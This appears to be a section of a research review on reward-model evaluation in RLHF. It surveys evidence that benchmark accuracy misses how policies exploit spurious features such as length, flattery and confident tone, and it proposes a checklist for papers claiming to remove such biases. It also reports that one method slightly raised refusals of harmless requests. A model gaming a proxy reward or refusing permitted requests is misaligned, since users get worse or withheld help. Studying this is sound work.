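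In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues (2024) scored four reward models on RewardBench and used each to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The reward model with the highest score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average score on later tests, while one that scored 73.6 produced the best policy. But the policies' averages differed by at most 1.2 points, each came from a single run, and PPO used a lower KL coefficient with the larger reward models. The experiment shows that the ranking can reverse, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

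*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (2023) further trained a reward model to respond consistently to contrasting instructions. The model's accuracy on preference tests changed by at most one point, but human raters found the resulting policy useful 57.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% without the extra training. This result also comes from a single run.

*RewardBench 2* also found that high benchmark scores could fail to carry over to PPO when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages. This is consistent with the theorem, in which the outcome depends on the reference policy. However, an experiment with mismatched models does not isolate that cause, because the policy's answers may be closer to the reward model's training data when both models share a base.

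### Thirty papers and a checklist

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough to certify that its method had succeeded. Five contained evidence that the true reward had fallen in at least one setting. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure a stated set of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the method's effect on a policy.

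Not all five failures show a recommended method making things worse. Two come from their own best-of-64 tests, where the effects were small. Two others concern length-balanced training data, which Bu and colleagues used only as a baseline for ALBM. In the fifth, adding a length penalty to DPO lowered the win rate on summaries from about 56% to 45% at one value of β. The researchers who introduced that penalty did not consider the drop significant, but Lamparth and colleagues did.

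Even the most thorough papers measured little beyond quality and length. In the 2026 version of the Crome paper, a policy trained with three rounds of DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 59.9% using Crome and 52.4% using an ordinary reward model. The paper's best-of-n tests also tracked refusals of harmless requests, which were more common with Crome at every n, by 0.1 to 0.7 points. That increase is small, but accuracy on fixed preference pairs would not have revealed it. No paper in the survey measured how confident the optimised policy sounded, although reward models often favour confident answers.

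Lamparth and colleagues propose that a paper claiming to have removed a bias should:

- optimise a policy against the edited reward, by best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run, and report the change in true reward, using a judge that does not share the reward's standard;
- report how other features of the policy's answers changed, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy;
- give the standard deviation of the reward before and after the edit, since ranking accuracy cannot detect a change in scale;
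- repeat the test with at least two reference policies from different lineages;
- estimate the correction on more than one audit set, such as one with human labels and one with labels from a language model;
- try weaker versions of the edit if the true reward does not rise, and publish the results for each strength.

Their own GRPO and best-of-64 experiments meet only part of this list because each used a single reference policy. Meeting the full list would take a lot of resources for every paper, but best-of-n needs no policy training, so measuring several features of the selected answers would add little work.

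### Applying the test to the other defences

The same limit applies to ensembles, because the argument holds whenever a developer replaces one reward with another. An ensemble may rank more fixed pairs correctly and still produce a worse policy, depending on how its errors relate to what the reference policy tends to write. Lamparth and colleagues' survey placed *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein and colleagues, among the twelve papers with better policies but insufficient evidence. *Helping or Herding?* described exploits that survived ensembling, but did not systematically compare how much the exploited features shifted with an ensemble and with a single reward model.

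An ensemble does not target any particular feature, so a shift in any spurious feature would count against a clean success. If the ensemble let the policy optimise further before the true reward fell, the answers might become both better and longer. That would still be a success, and a developer might reasonably accept the extra length as a side effect.

Conservative objectives are even harder to assess with benchmarks of reward models. A KL penalty does not change the reward model, so the reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs is the same for every value of β. Researchers have to test the policy instead, and they generally do. But the outcome labels don't suit these methods well. In the substitution row of the three-feature example, raising β from 1 to 2 with the original proxy would halve average flattery, from 1.5 to 0.75, and average accuracy, from 1.25 to 0.63. This would count as harmful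 bias substitution in the table of outcomes, because the true reward fell and another spurious feature shifted, even though the policy had only moved less far from the reference policy.

Plotting the true reward and each spurious feature against divergence from the reference policy would allow a fairer comparison of all three defences. The plots would show whether a method improves answers at a given divergence or only keeps the policy closer to the reference. They would also reveal exploits that need little divergence, such as padding that the reference policy already produces.
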